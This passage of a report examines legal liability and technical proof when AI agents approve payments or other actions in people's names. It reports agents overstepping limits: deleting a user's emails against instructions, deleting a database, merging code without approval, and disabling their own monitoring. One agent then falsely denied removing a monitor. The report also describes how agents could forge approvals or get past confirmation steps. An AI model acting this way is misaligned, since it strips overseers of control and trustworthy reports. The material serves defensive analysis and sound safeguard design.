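The problem is worse when someone signs several times in a single continuous session, because only the first signature requires all the components. Each later signature requires just one, which must be something that only that individual can use. An agent that becomes active after the manager's first signature therefore needs to supply only that one component. Biometric signatures are subject to a different requirement, which doesn't refer to collaboration: they must be designed so that only their owner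 can use them.

Section 11.200 is one of the criteria the FDA uses to decide whether to accept electronic signatures as equivalent to handwritten ones. The company's immediate risk is therefore that the FDA will no longer accept the signatures on its batch records as equivalent. The section doesn't assign liability for a bad batch.

### American payment orders

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act leaves bank transfers to another model law, the Uniform Commercial Code, whose Article 4A governs most transfers between businesses. The New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025) gives the state's version of the central rule, section 4A-202. A payment order binds the customer if they authorised it or are answerable for it under the law of agency. Otherwise, it is still effective "whether or not authorized" if the bank and customer agreed on a commercially reasonable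 security procedure and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith.

The court decides what is commercially reasonable. It considers the customer's wishes, the customer's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. If a customer refuses a reasonable procedure, chooses its own instead, and agrees on record to be bound by the result, the law deems that choice reasonable. A US appeals court decided such a dispute in 2014. Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that handled money for property sales, had declined its bank's offer to require two users for every payment. Thieves used malware on an employee's computer to send out $440,000, and the court left the loss with the company.

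New York changed the wording slightly, effective 3 June 2026. The bank must now prove that it met "the bank's obligations" under the procedure. If the agreed procedure makes the customer responsible for ensuring that approvers click in person, the bank is unlikely to lose its protection when the customer fails to do so.

The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Unenforceability of certain verified payment orders* still gives the customer one way to recover the money. The customer must prove that the order was not caused, directly or indirectly, by "a person" whom it had entrusted with payment duties, who gained access to its transmitting facilities, or who obtained, from a source it controlled, information that helped to breach the procedure. It does not matter whether the customer was at fault.

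The company would probably fail if it argued that no person caused an order that its agent sent unprompted. The argument relies on the Code's definition of a person, which covers individuals and organisations but not software. But the clerk had payment duties and caused the order indirectly by giving the agent access to the browser. If an attacker steered the agent, the attacker is a person who gained access to the company's facilities. The argument has some force only where nobody steered the agent and nobody with payment duties gave it access, and even then the company has the burden of proof.

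The company can get more protection by contract. Under the New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, a bank may agree in writing to limit its right to keep the money. The company can also restrict which orders the bank may accept, for example by requiring a telephone call to the manager for any order above $100,000. A bank that ignores a valid restriction loses the protection of the rule.

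### Unauthorised payments in the EU

PSD2, the 2015 EU directive now in force, has no special regime for payments by agents, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Under the directive, a payment made without the payer's consent is unauthorised, and the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The payer bears at most €50 of the loss, unless they acted fraudulently or failed, intentionally or through gross negligence, to protect their credentials, in which case they bear all of it.

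The bank has to prove that the payer authorised the payment, and its record that somebody passed the security checks is not necessarily enough. These checks are normally "strong customer authentication", which requires two independent proofs of identity and, for online payments, a code tied to the amount and payee. If the bank did not require strong customer authentication, the payer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently.

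A Payment Services Regulation will replace much of the directive, but it is not yet law. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the member states adopted their position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament still has to hold its second reading. The chair of its economic committee has said she would recommend accepting the text unchanged.

The agreed text, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, contains a new clause under which a payment is not authorised if "a third party" initiated or changed it without the user's consent, including with credentials obtained by fraud. Another paragraph of the same article makes any payment without consent unauthorised, whoever or whatever initiated it. A bank therefore could not settle the matter by arguing that the clerk's agent is the company's own tool and so not a third party.

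Other changes could help or hurt a company with agents. Before a bank concludes that a customer was grossly negligent, it must ask for the customer's account of events, and it may not treat silence as an admission. But a bank that has objective reasons to suspect gross negligence will be able to withhold the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigates. Under the directive, only suspected fraud justifies a delay. If someone raises a spending limit remotely, the increase takes effect only after four hours, unless the customer has opted out, and the bank must notify the customer at once. If an agent in the browser asked for a higher limit, a person would therefore have time to stop it.

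The text also creates a refund for people tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. Only consumers can claim it, so it would not cover a finance clerk. But the preamble says that fraudsters can take over the whole process of consent, and that courts should consider the conditions under which a customer agreed. A company could use that passage to argue that an approval obtained by deception was not consent at all.

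### Who bears the €480,000

Suppose the invoice was fake. The agent clicked "approve" in the clerk's name, the manager approved in good faith after reading the agent's summary, and the money is gone. The bank followed its agreed procedure, which a court would find reasonable, and required strong authentication, which the agent passed. The table compares a New York bank with an EU bank that applies the directive's standard rules.

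| How the agent came to approve | New York, Article 4A | EU, current directive |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk told it to | The company | The company, most likely |
| The clerk let it into the browser for invoices only | The company | The bank, except for up to €50; the company if there was gross negligence |
| The clerk did neither | The company, unless it proves that the breach did not come from its side | The bank, except for up to €50 |

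The manager's genuine approval may not make the payment authorised, because the bank had agreed to act on two approvals and received only one. This hardly matters in New York, because the order is effective anyway. In the EU, the bank would argue that the manager consented for the company, and the company would reply that one person's approval was not enough.

The clerk may have told the agent to approve payments against company policy. The company could then deny that it consented, but the bank would answer that an employee deliberately handed over credentials. The company would probably lose whichever argument is accepted.

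The result is least certain for a careless clerk in the EU, where the company bears either €50 or the full €480,000, depending on whether the clerk was grossly negligent. The directive's preamble describes gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a payment code next to the card in plain view. To a security specialist, letting an agent write in a browser that is logged in to the bank looks similar, but many office workers would see it as normal use of a product their employer bought. A clear warning from the bank would weaken the clerk's position considerably.

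Banks have reason to issue such warnings. In *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, Vogel (2026) writes that the brokerage Schwab is blocking unauthorised agents and that JPMorgan Chase will not admit unvetted ones. Under the new regulation, a bank's terms of use must be objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate, so a company could challenge a blanket ban on agents.

A business customer may also have less protection than the table suggests. PSD2 lets banks and business customers agree to set aside the €50 cap and the rules on proof. If the company signed such terms, its position in the EU may be close to the one in New York.

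Under the directive, the company must also notify the bank promptly after discovering the payment and, unless the contract sets another limit, within 13 months. The new regulation extends this to 18 months. Vogel cites a public record of 59 incidents involving AI agents, which took a median of 70 days to be discovered. Most companies would therefore meet the deadline, but a fraudster would typically have had more than two months to move the money.

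Whoever bears the loss may try to recover it from the agent's supplier. If the supplier were a licensed payment initiation service, which places payment orders at the customer's request, EU law would require it to reimburse the bank for unauthorised payments for which it was responsible. The law firm Ashurst asks whether suppliers of payment agents need such a licence. If the agent used the clerk's browser, the bank would not know there was a supplier to pursue. The company would have to rely on its contract with the supplier. Vogel's organisation, EqualAI, ran a simulated crisis with senior executives in which the mock company's supplier contracts did not cover who was responsible for an agent's errors.

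### A purchase the user had ruled out

In a common variant of the careless case, the user gives the agent access but tells it not to act. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order through the user's account, the agent provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task the user set.

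The retailer was not careless, because it received a valid access token that permitted purchases. The user may have approved that token weeks earlier. The ban on buying existed only in the agent provider's system.

Without the link, the result may depend on who has to prove what. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the retailer can point out that the user's own electronic agent placed the order, and the user then has to explain why a private instruction should affect the retailer. Under EU payment rules, the bank has to prove that the user consented to this purchase, and neither the token nor the charge proves that. With the same three records, the user could have to pay for the shirt under the Act but be entitled to a refund under the EU rules.

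Luitel proposes a signed record that links the user's account, the agent, the task and its limits. The retailer would check this record before accepting an order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard for purchases by agents, supplies part of this evidence but does not determine who bears the loss. Luitel adds that the AI AGENT Act, a bill now before the US Senate, would not expressly require such a chain of evidence across companies.

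Better records would settle the shirt dispute but not every dispute. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggests checking first whether the user authorised the agent at all, and then whether each payment stayed within the limits. The shirt purchase fell outside those limits. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes cases that are harder to classify, such as an agent that misreads an update and pays a genuine invoice twice, or one that pays an invoice matching a purchase order although the company disputes the goods. Such payments may be within every limit the user set even though the user would have refused them. Ashfords argues that agents would be hard to trust if users bore all of these losses, and that useful automation could become uneconomic if providers did.

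### Official positions on agents' acts

Authorities have begun to address the problem, mostly by consulting on it. In May, the law firm Freshfields (2026) found no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit. On 14 July, the British government published its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). According to Linklaters' *UK to future-proof payment services*, the government is asking how consent and authentication standards and liability for unauthorised payments should adapt to agents that can start, approve and execute payments.

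California has gone further on one point. Vogel reports that companies there can no longer avoid civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. In a California lawsuit over the fake invoice, neither the company nor the agent's supplier could use that defense, but the court would still have to decide how to divide the loss between them.

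## Forged approvals

Before a court could divide the loss from the fake invoice, it would have to establish what was wrong with the approval. People often call any payment an agent makes without a proper sign-off "unauthorised", but that word covers several different failures, only some of which are forgeries.

An approval is forged if a record or message that the relying service counts as an approval attributes it to a particular person who did not give it. A person gives an approval by making it themselves, or by deciding on the action and having someone else pass the decision on. A manager who reads the invoice and tells an assistant to click "approve" has therefore given an approval, although the assistant's click would still break a rule that requires the manager to click personally.

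Here, "forged" means only that the bank's record of approval is false, whatever the agent's motive. The crime of forgery usually requires an intent to deceive, and a court may not recognise any intent in an agent that clicks a button because the task seems to need it.

A forged approval can involve a false approver or a false act. A false approver is an invented person or someone imitating a real one. In a false act, someone or something else uses the real approver's login, key or email account without their involvement. Stricter identity checks help against false approvers but do little against false acts, because they confirm the real approver's identity.

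| What happens to the €480,000 | What the record contains | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Someone imitating the finance manager's voice approves the payment by telephone | The manager's approval | Forged: false approver |
| The agent clicks "approve" in the manager's logged-in browser | The manager's approval | Forged: false act |
| The agent pays by a route that never asks for approval | No approval | Skipped approval |
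| The agent may pay up to €100,000 alone, and splits the invoice into five payments of €96,000 | The agent's general permission | Exceeded permission |
| The manager is on leave, and the deputy whom company rules allow to step in approves | The deputy's approval, in the deputy's name | Valid delegation |

Mismatched and pressured approvals are not forged, because a real approver gives them. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, for example, the approvals were mismatched. The signers were genuine, but their screens displayed false information about what they were signing.

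Delegation is the hardest of these to classify, because a clerk who tells an agent to approve whatever it thinks is right has agreed to the arrangement. The approval still counts as forged unless the rule allows someone else to decide and the record doesn't present the agent's decision as the clerk's own.

### Agents that did not ask

The best-known case of an agent acting without approval did not involve forgery. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to her main email inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which Yue repeatedly tries to stop the agent while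 it keeps deleting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

The agent skipped Yue's approval. Her requirement was only an instruction in the conversation, the email service had no record of it, and the agent never told the service that she had agreed. The approval would have been forged if there had been a confirmation step and the agent had completed it in her name.

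ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) reports Yue's explanation that the real inbox was so large that the agent lost her original instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that an agent's working memory fills up during a long task, so the software compresses its contents, and that the instruction was lost in this compression. But Gizmodo reports that the agent later acknowledged remembering the instruction and violating it, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The agent may have seen the instruction again in Yue's later messages, or it may have produced a plausible apology. Either way, its account is not good evidence of what it had in memory when it deleted the emails.

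ICAEW, an accountancy body, collects similar incidents. In one, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent then quoted a rule against running certain destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. Again, the agent was required to ask first, but it did not forge an approval.

An incident at Amazon's cloud business is closer to an exceeded permission than to a forged approval. The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 an engineer let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, try to fix a problem on its own, which disrupted a cost-analysis system for 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access rights and argued that any tool or person could have caused the same problem. If Amazon is right, the system allowed the agent to do more than its operators intended.

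### Permission that nobody gave

OpenAI disclosed two incidents on 20 October 2026 in which agents inferred a permission from instructions about something else. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in one, on 3 October, an agent was instructed not to send messages while it searched the company's workplace chat. The agent treated this instruction as a reason to suppress alerts to OpenAI's security team. In the other, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent removed a monitoring component so that a program would match the reference code it had been given, then falsely told the user that it had not removed the component.

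Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, describes in more detail how each instruction turned into a permission. In the first case, the agent at first decided the ban on messages did not cover safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them, but the first agent changed its mind and overruled the warning. In the other case, a different agent had already said never to disable the monitor. When the agent passed the job on, it softened this to "as appropriate", and both it and the receiving agent took the softer wording as permission.

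Neither case is a forged approval, because no record stated that a person had agreed to weaken the monitoring. The false denial was about the agent's own conduct, not anyone's consent. But if the agent had written in the change history that the user had approved the removal, that entry alone would have been a forged approval.

The softened instruction is arguably more worrying for approvals than the lie. Suppose a manager approves a payment on the condition that someone first confirms the bank account by telephone. If the approval passes through two or three agents, it could reach the portal without that condition, even if no agent intended to deceive anyone.

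OpenAI has said that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI has since updated the automated reviewer that checks its coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring.

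### Imitated executives

In early 2024, fraudsters posed as approvers to steal from Arup, a British engineering firm. A finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a phishing message and then joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other staff. Fortune (2024) reports that he put aside his initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) in 15 transfers. According to Dezeen, police said he felt reassured because the others on the call looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised. He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters. The South China Morning Post reports that police had not seen a fake video conference used in such a scheme in the city before.

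In Building Design's *Cyber attack believed to have originated in Hong Kong*, Arup states that the fraudsters compromised none of its internal systems, so they did not need the chief financial officer's password. A search of the login records would have found nothing wrong, because the forged instruction never passed through a system that checked who was giving it. The employee made the transfers himself, but his judgement was based on a deception, so the forged approval from above led him to give a pressured one.

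People ran this fraud and used AI to produce the faces and voices, so it is evidence of how convincing an imitation can be, but not of what AI agents do on their own. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, told the World Economic Forum (2025) that someone with very little technical skill can copy a voice, an image or even a video with freely available tools.

Business software can make an impersonation more convincing. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* describes an indictment over an alleged $129 million fraud. In October 2024 an employee of a New York investment bank received an email written as though it came from the chief executive. It arrived through an electronic signature service, with a confidentiality agreement attached. An employee authorised a wire transfer, but the bank's back office stopped it. An electronic signature service can record that someone signed a document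 without establishing the sender's identity.

### Robo-signing

Mass-produced human approvals are older than AI agents. In many US states, a lender that wants to foreclose on a home must give a court a sworn statement about the debt from someone who knows the facts. In late 2010 and early 2011, regulators began to investigate large mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments on home loans. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Legal Enforcement of the National Mortgage Settlement* explains that employees' testimony helped prompt the investigations by raising concerns that staff were signing these statements without personal knowledge of what was in them.

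The press called this "robo-signing", a name that covered both forgery and a different abuse, in which employees signed stacks of statements under their own names without reading them. Those signatures were genuine, but the employees had exercised no judgement, like the insurance doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal.

DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents and filed them with public property registers, forged signatures. Its clients had authorised only certain employees to sign. According to a court filing quoted by HousingWire, DocX told those employees to let unauthorised colleagues sign for them, and had the documents notarised as if the authorised person had signed. National Mortgage Professional's *Former DocX President Faces Jail Time in Robo-Signing Probe* (2012) reports that this was company policy in 2009 and was called "surrogate signing". National Mortgage News'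 *Former DocX Mortgage Processor Pleads Guilty to Racketeering* reports that county officials in Michigan suspected forgery in about 1,000 documents bearing the name "Linda Green".

DocX used these methods to produce and file more documents, and hired temporary workers to act as authorised signers to increase profits further, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Former DocX Exec Sentenced to Five Years for Robo-Signing Scam*. The Justice Department's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Admits Role* puts the total at more than a million documents over six years. DocX's former president, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty to federal and state charges and was sentenced to five years in prison. Missouri's attorney general, quoted by Inman (2012), said that surrogate signing "crosses the threshold into criminal activity".

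The authorised signers at DocX went along with others signing their names, but this did not make the signatures genuine. The clients had chosen particular people to sign and did not know that others were doing it, and the property registers relied on the names and the notary's certificate. An approver who lets an agent approve in their name is in a similar position. Their consent settles matters between them and the agent, but if the rule reserves the decision for the approver, the bank or the auditor still doesn't have the approval it requires.

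In 2012 large servicers settled with the federal government and most states. National Mortgage Professional's *Landmark $25 Billion Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court* lists the terms as $20 billion in relief for borrowers, $5 billion in cash, and new standards for paperwork. The *Consent Judgment* (2012) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sets out those standards for Bank of America, which did not admit the allegations. The standards applied for three and a half years under an independent monitor.

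The standards address all four of the facts that an approval is meant to prove:

- **Identity:** each sworn statement had to come from an individual and give that person's correct name, employer and job title.
- **Act:** the person had to sign by hand. The judgment banned signature stamps and other mechanical or electronic signatures, except in permitted electronic filings.
- **Content:** all the information that a form required had to be complete when the person signed it.
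- **Judgement:** signers had to review reliable evidence of the borrower's default themselves. The bank had to employ enough people, train them and give them reasonable time, and it could not pay them by volume in a way that encouraged haste.

The bank also had to replace defective statements in pending cases at its own expense. The standards allowed an outside firm to sign on the bank's behalf under a power of attorney, but the statement had to identify the signer accurately.

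The rules on staffing, time and pay were probably the most valuable, because they dealt with the reason people had stopped reading. The handwriting rule was weaker than it looks, because DocX employees forged signatures by signing other people's names by hand, which a ban on stamps would not have prevented. The rule would at least have kept a person involved in every forgery. Surrogate signing took many employees, each of whom spent time on it and could later testify. An agent with a stored login can approve a thousand documents as easily as one, without anyone's help.

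### Seventy-one approvals in one person's name

The most detailed evidence from everyday work comes from Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds credit-analysis software. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), by the company's technical lead, compares twelve weeks of records from GitHub, where the company keeps its code, with saved transcripts of its AI agents' work. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which customers use to check a supplier's security controls, and had chosen to offer the auditor evidence that someone other than the author had approved each code change.

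Between 3 and 16 October 2026, 263 changes entered the main version of the code, excluding automatic updates of outside components. All had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from the technical lead's account, and an agent had submitted that approval each time. Markers showed that an agent had also helped to write 57 of the 71 changes. GitHub recorded these as one person checking another's work, although agents may have done most of the writing and checking. Over a slightly longer period, starting on 28 September, the lead's account approved 86 changes by colleagues, and an agent submitted every approval.

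Manji, the lead, had designed the workflow, so no agent was acting without permission. An agent reviewed a colleague's change, checked that the automatic tests had passed and approved it through Manji's account. Some of these approvals relayed a decision Manji had made. Manji left others to agents, with instructions to review the change critically, and kept no record of which approvals were which.

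The approvals in which an agent passed on a decision were genuine. Those that Manji left to an agent fit the definition of a forged approval if the rule required a person's judgement, because GitHub presents them as the technical lead's. The rule may not have required it, since SOC 2 does not prescribe review by two people and the company's own rule required only approval by someone other than the author. "Undisclosed delegation" may be the fairer description. The case is also much less serious than DocX, because Manji has published the problem and proposes telling auditors about it. Still, Manji expects that an auditor would read all of these approvals as the technical lead's own.

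Bashi also had more familiar failures. In August, an agent told to research and report but take no action merged two changes. In late September and on 1 October, agents used the lead's account to suspend the approval rule, merge changes and restore the rule, mostly under a recorded emergency procedure. Of the 17 changes that broke the company's rule in that period, 13 received approval only afterwards and four never received it.

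Manji found the 17 skipped approvals by checking whether each change had a valid approval and a passed test before it. The 71 approvals submitted by agents passed the same check, so an auditor using it would not find them. Only the transcripts linked those approvals to agents, and even the transcripts did not show who had made each decision.

Manji argues that agents made old control weaknesses at Bashi matter more often but created no new kind of failure, since people had shared accounts and written unenforced rules long before. Of 45 standing corrections the company wrote for its agents, 35 existed only as text, with nothing to enforce them.

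### How much evidence there is

There is very little public evidence of agents forging a named approver's consent in ordinary use. None of the incidents described here clearly shows an agent recording a person's approval unprompted and without that person's knowledge. Bashi comes closest, but the approver in that case had set up the arrangement. The case also involves only one small company and was studied by the person whose account was involved.

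In experiments reported in 2026, Breckenridge and colleagues found that agents under attack could get past some approval steps when they could reach the channel that carried the approval. Results varied widely by model, and no attack succeeded against the Claude models tested. Because an attacker was steering the agents, the success rates do not show how often an agent would do this in normal work.

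*AI Obedience Is Crumbling*, by Barrientos, reports a study that documented about 700 cases of AI systems disobeying their users over five months. The examples include deleted files and ignored shutdown commands. These are failures to follow instructions rather than false claims of approval, so broader counts like this one don't measure how often agents forge approvals.

The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring. An approver would probably notice a forged approval that sent €480,000 to a stranger, but might never notice one that released a routine payment they would have approved anyway. The evidence may also disappear quickly. Bashi's agent software deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, and without them the 71 approvals would have looked like any other approvals.

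## Proving that a person, and not the agent, approved

Saved transcripts like Bashi's can help an auditor, but a bank decides whether to pay before anyone looks at them, so it needs an approval that the agent could not have produced.

Breckenridge and colleagues work out when it is possible to prove that a person, and not the agent, approved. They call a procedure that achieves this "inalienable human-in-the-loop", or I-HITL, because the agent cannot remove the person from it. They assume that the agent fully controls the platform, which is the computer between the person and the service. To defend this assumption, they point out that agents have already escaped restricted environments and that language models can find and exploit unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. They then add a trusted device that the agent does not control. This could be a phone, a hardware wallet (a small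 device that stores cryptocurrency keys) or a secure chip inside the platform itself. A place can also serve this purpose, such as a bank branch that the clerk visits in person.

### Completeness and approval-binding

An I-HITL protocol starts with enrolment, in which the service obtains a verification key, vk, for checking later approvals. For each approval it needs, the service obtains a proof, π, that the person approved a particular message, m, such as an order to pay €480,000 to a given account. Verify(vk, m, π) returns 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise.

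The protocol must be complete, meaning that the service gets a valid proof whenever everyone follows the protocol, nobody interferes and the person agrees. Without this requirement, a bank that rejected every payment would count as perfectly secure.

It must also be approval-binding, meaning that the service never accepts a proof for a message the person did not approve, whatever the agent does. In symbols, if Verify(vk, m\*, π\*) = 1 for any message m\* and proof π\* that the agent can produce, then Approved(m\*) = 1. Approving m\* means agreeing to a request for exactly that message, a physical act that no program on the platform can perform. The agent may start any number of approval sessions and interfere with enrolment, so the definition also rules out attacks in which the agent enrols its own key.

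The agent can still block or delay messages. It could hold up the payment by stopping the clerk's approval from reaching the bank, without forging an approval.

### Why no protocol works through the agent's computer alone

If everything the person sees and sends passes through the platform, no complete protocol can be approval-binding. Suppose the bank has a complete protocol. The agent can run a program that follows the steps the protocol prescribes for the clerk. When the bank's request arrives, the agent passes it to the program instead of showing it on the screen, and has the program agree. The bank exchanges messages only with the platform, so it receives exactly what a willing clerk would have sent. Because the protocol is complete, the bank must accept. The real clerk has seen nothing, so the protocol is not approval-binding.

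In the model, a password cannot distinguish the real clerk from the simulated one. Nobody starts with any knowledge, so the clerk must have set the password through the platform, where the agent could read it. The result does not cover a password agreed in a bank branch, because the branch is then a trusted party. Even that password is secret only until the clerk first types it into the browser, and the agent can then attach it to a different payment.

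A puzzle that only people can solve would also stop the agent from imitating the clerk, but such puzzles are now hard to find. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a program that passes every challenge in reCAPTCHA v2, a common test for telling people from bots, in no more attempts than a person needs.

### What a trusted device has to do

Adding a device does not help if the agent can impersonate it. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore label each one-way channel by what the agent can do on it:

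- **Insecure (ins):** the agent can read every message, change it and insert its own.
- **Authentic (auth):** the agent can read messages but cannot change or insert any.
- **Confidential (conf):** the agent cannot read messages but can insert its own.
- **Secure (sec):** the agent can neither read nor insert messages.

The main result, Theorem 7, gives the exact conditions under which a complete, approval-binding protocol exists. The device must be able to show the person something the agent cannot read, or receive something from the person that the agent cannot forge. The service must also be able to send the device something the agent cannot read, or receive something from the device that the agent cannot forge.

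Write H for the human, T for the trusted device, S for the service, and ℓ(A→B) for the label of the channel from A to B. The condition is then:

(ℓ(T→H) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(H→T) ∈ {auth, sec}) **and** (ℓ(S→T) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(T→S) ∈ {auth, sec})

Both halves are necessary, for the same reason that the platform alone fails. The agent can impersonate the clerk to the device if the link between the clerk and the device is too weak, and it can impersonate both to the bank if the link between the device and the bank is too weak.

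Breckenridge and colleagues give a working procedure for each case to show that the condition is also sufficient. If the clerk can send the device something the agent cannot forge, the clerk sends the payment details that way and the device signs them. If the device can show the clerk something the agent cannot read, it displays the payment with a fresh code, which the clerk types into the browser. The agent can then read the code, but the device will accept it only for that payment.

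To enrol, the device can generate a key pair and send the bank the public key over a channel the agent cannot forge. Alternatively, the bank can send the device a secret key, which the device uses to sign its new public key.

The proofs treat cryptography as perfect, so nobody can guess a fresh code or forge a signature. A real bank using a six-digit code would also have to limit the number of guesses.

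### Keys, screens and buttons

A bank has to infer channel labels from the device because it cannot observe them. Breckenridge and colleagues treat a device as having only the properties that the service can verify.

The link between device and bank depends on a secret key. Attestation lets the bank check that the key is inside the device. Without it, the bank cannot tell the clerk's device from a program the agent wrote, and both channels count as insecure. The bank also needs to know whether the owner can extract the key. Many cryptocurrency wallets let owners copy the key to recover their money if the device breaks. An attested key that the owner can copy is good evidence only if the owner does not give the copy to the agent. Breckenridge and colleagues call a key "encumbered" if the owner has no way to let the agent impersonate the device, including by registering a second device for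 the agent to use.

Manufacturers attest keys in different formats, which makes the attestations hard to check for a bank with many customers. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes translating them into four levels, from keys held in ordinary software to keys in hardware that also isolates the agent's own program. A service could then require a level without understanding every manufacturer's certificates. Ganesan has not yet built the system and applies the levels to agents' keys, but a bank could grade approvers' keys the same way.

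The link between person and device depends on the screen and the input. A trusted display is one where the agent cannot fake a request from the device. Browser tabs don't qualify because an agent can copy their appearance exactly, and text messages don't because sender names are easy to fake.

A trusted input is one that the agent cannot operate through software. The buttons on a hardware wallet qualify, as does a fingerprint sensor that reports directly to a phone's secure hardware. An ordinary phone touchscreen does not qualify, because an agent can tap "approve" with the same accessibility tools that let it operate other apps.

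A trusted button works only with a trusted display. Pressing the button conveys only "yes", so an agent that controls the screen can show a harmless request and use the person's press to approve a harmful one. A trusted keypad avoids this problem because the person can enter the account number and amount directly.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill measured the effect of a trusted display in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026). When the agent misdescribed its planned action, the attack succeeded 54% of the time. With a trusted confirmation card, the rate fell to 3%, provided that the approver compared the card with the task. Moving the confirmation to a second device was not measurably better than using a trusted confirmation on the same computer.

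That result is compatible with Theorem 7, which requires isolation from the agent but not a separate device, and it could save companies money. However, a confirmation displayed by ordinary software on the clerk's computer can be trusted only until the agent takes over the operating system, the case Breckenridge and colleagues set out to cover.

### Approvers who would rather not approve

The discussion so far assumes that the clerk is honest. Breckenridge and colleagues call a guarantee weak if it holds only when the person uses the device as intended, and strong if it holds even when the person tries to hand approval over to the agent.

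A weak guarantee is often enough for people protecting their own money. Someone who asks to confirm every purchase by a shopping agent gains little by defeating the safeguard.

Legal duties are different because the person or company bound by them may find them a nuisance. The authorised signers at DocX let others sign for them, and Manji set up the workflow in which agents approved code. A weak system would not have exposed either arrangement, since it assumes that the approver cooperates. A regulator needs evidence of a human decision that holds up even when the approver would have been willing to skip it. The strong guarantee also goes further than the sole control requirement in EU signature law, which a signatory may be able to meet while still letting someone else sign.

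Strong evidence of approval also works against the approver. If the bank has strong proof that the clerk approved the €480,000, the clerk can no longer plausibly blame the agent for the click. That helps a bank that must prove consent, but it hurts a clerk who was deceived into approving, because the proof looks the same with or without deception.

Even the strong guarantee depends on agents being unable to physically touch the device. A clerk could build a machine to press the buttons, but would then struggle to claim that the agent had pressed them without the clerk's knowledge. The clerk could also hand the device to a colleague. A fingerprint check makes that harder, but a phone can store several people's fingerprints, and the bank learns only that one of them matched.

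### Which devices qualify

Most of the tools that companies use for approvals today provide neither guarantee.

| Device | What it lacks | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message or email | A trusted display, a trusted input and a key | None |
| Code from an authenticator app | A display of the action, and a secret that the agent cannot copy | None |
| Push-approval app | Proof for the service that the key is in the genuine app | None |
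| FIDO2 security key | A screen | None |
| Bank card reader | Protection against an owner who lends the agent the card and PIN | Weak |
| Ledger hardware wallet | An app for approvals, which Countersign supplies | Strong with that app |
| Wultra Talisman bank token | Nothing the theorem requires | Strong |
| Countersign on Android | Nothing the theorem requires, if the operating system is intact | Strong |
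| Countersign on iPhone | Evidence that the operating system is intact | Strong only if the service assumes that it is |

One-time codes do not prove that a person approved an action. An agent that can read the person's inbox can read an emailed code. An authenticator app generates codes from a secret that the service usually displays as a QR code during enrolment. If the QR code appears on the platform's screen, the agent can copy the secret and generate valid codes from then on. Neither method shows the person which action the code will approve.

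Push-approval apps, such as Duo Mobile, come much closer. In its strictest configuration, Duo shows the action and requires a fingerprint or face scan. But it authorises enrolment with an activation code shown on the platform, so an agent that reads the code can enrol its own key. Duo's Android app now seems to send attestation, but the bank receives only Duo's report that the user allowed or denied the request. If the bank trusted Duo to check everything properly, the result on Android could be as good as a strong guarantee, but the bank would have no proof to show a court.

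The result for FIDO2 security keys is the most surprising, because they are among the best protections against stolen passwords. Their signing keys are attested and stay in the hardware, and the user has to touch the device. But most have no screen, so the clerk relies on the platform to describe what the touch will approve. The agent could display an order for printer paper while the device signs the €480,000 payment.

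Ganesan's design has a related weakness. The person reads a summary on their own device, then approves high-risk actions with a passkey, a login key of the same family. The signature covers the exact action but does not prove what the screen displayed.

Some banks issue card readers that do better, although they predate AI agents. The clerk inserts a bank card, enters the PIN and the payment details on the reader's own keypad, and types the resulting code into the browser. The bank wrote the key into the card and delivered it outside the platform, so the card does not need a manufacturer's attestation. The guarantee is weak only because the reader itself holds no secret. A clerk tired of approvals could leave the card in a reader connected to the computer and tell the agent the PIN.

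The Talisman, a USB token that banks issue to customers, has its own screen and keypad, and its key never leaves the chip. Ledger's wallets have equally suitable hardware, but none of Ledger's own apps uses it for general approvals. Breckenridge and colleagues found no other standalone devices that meet their conditions.
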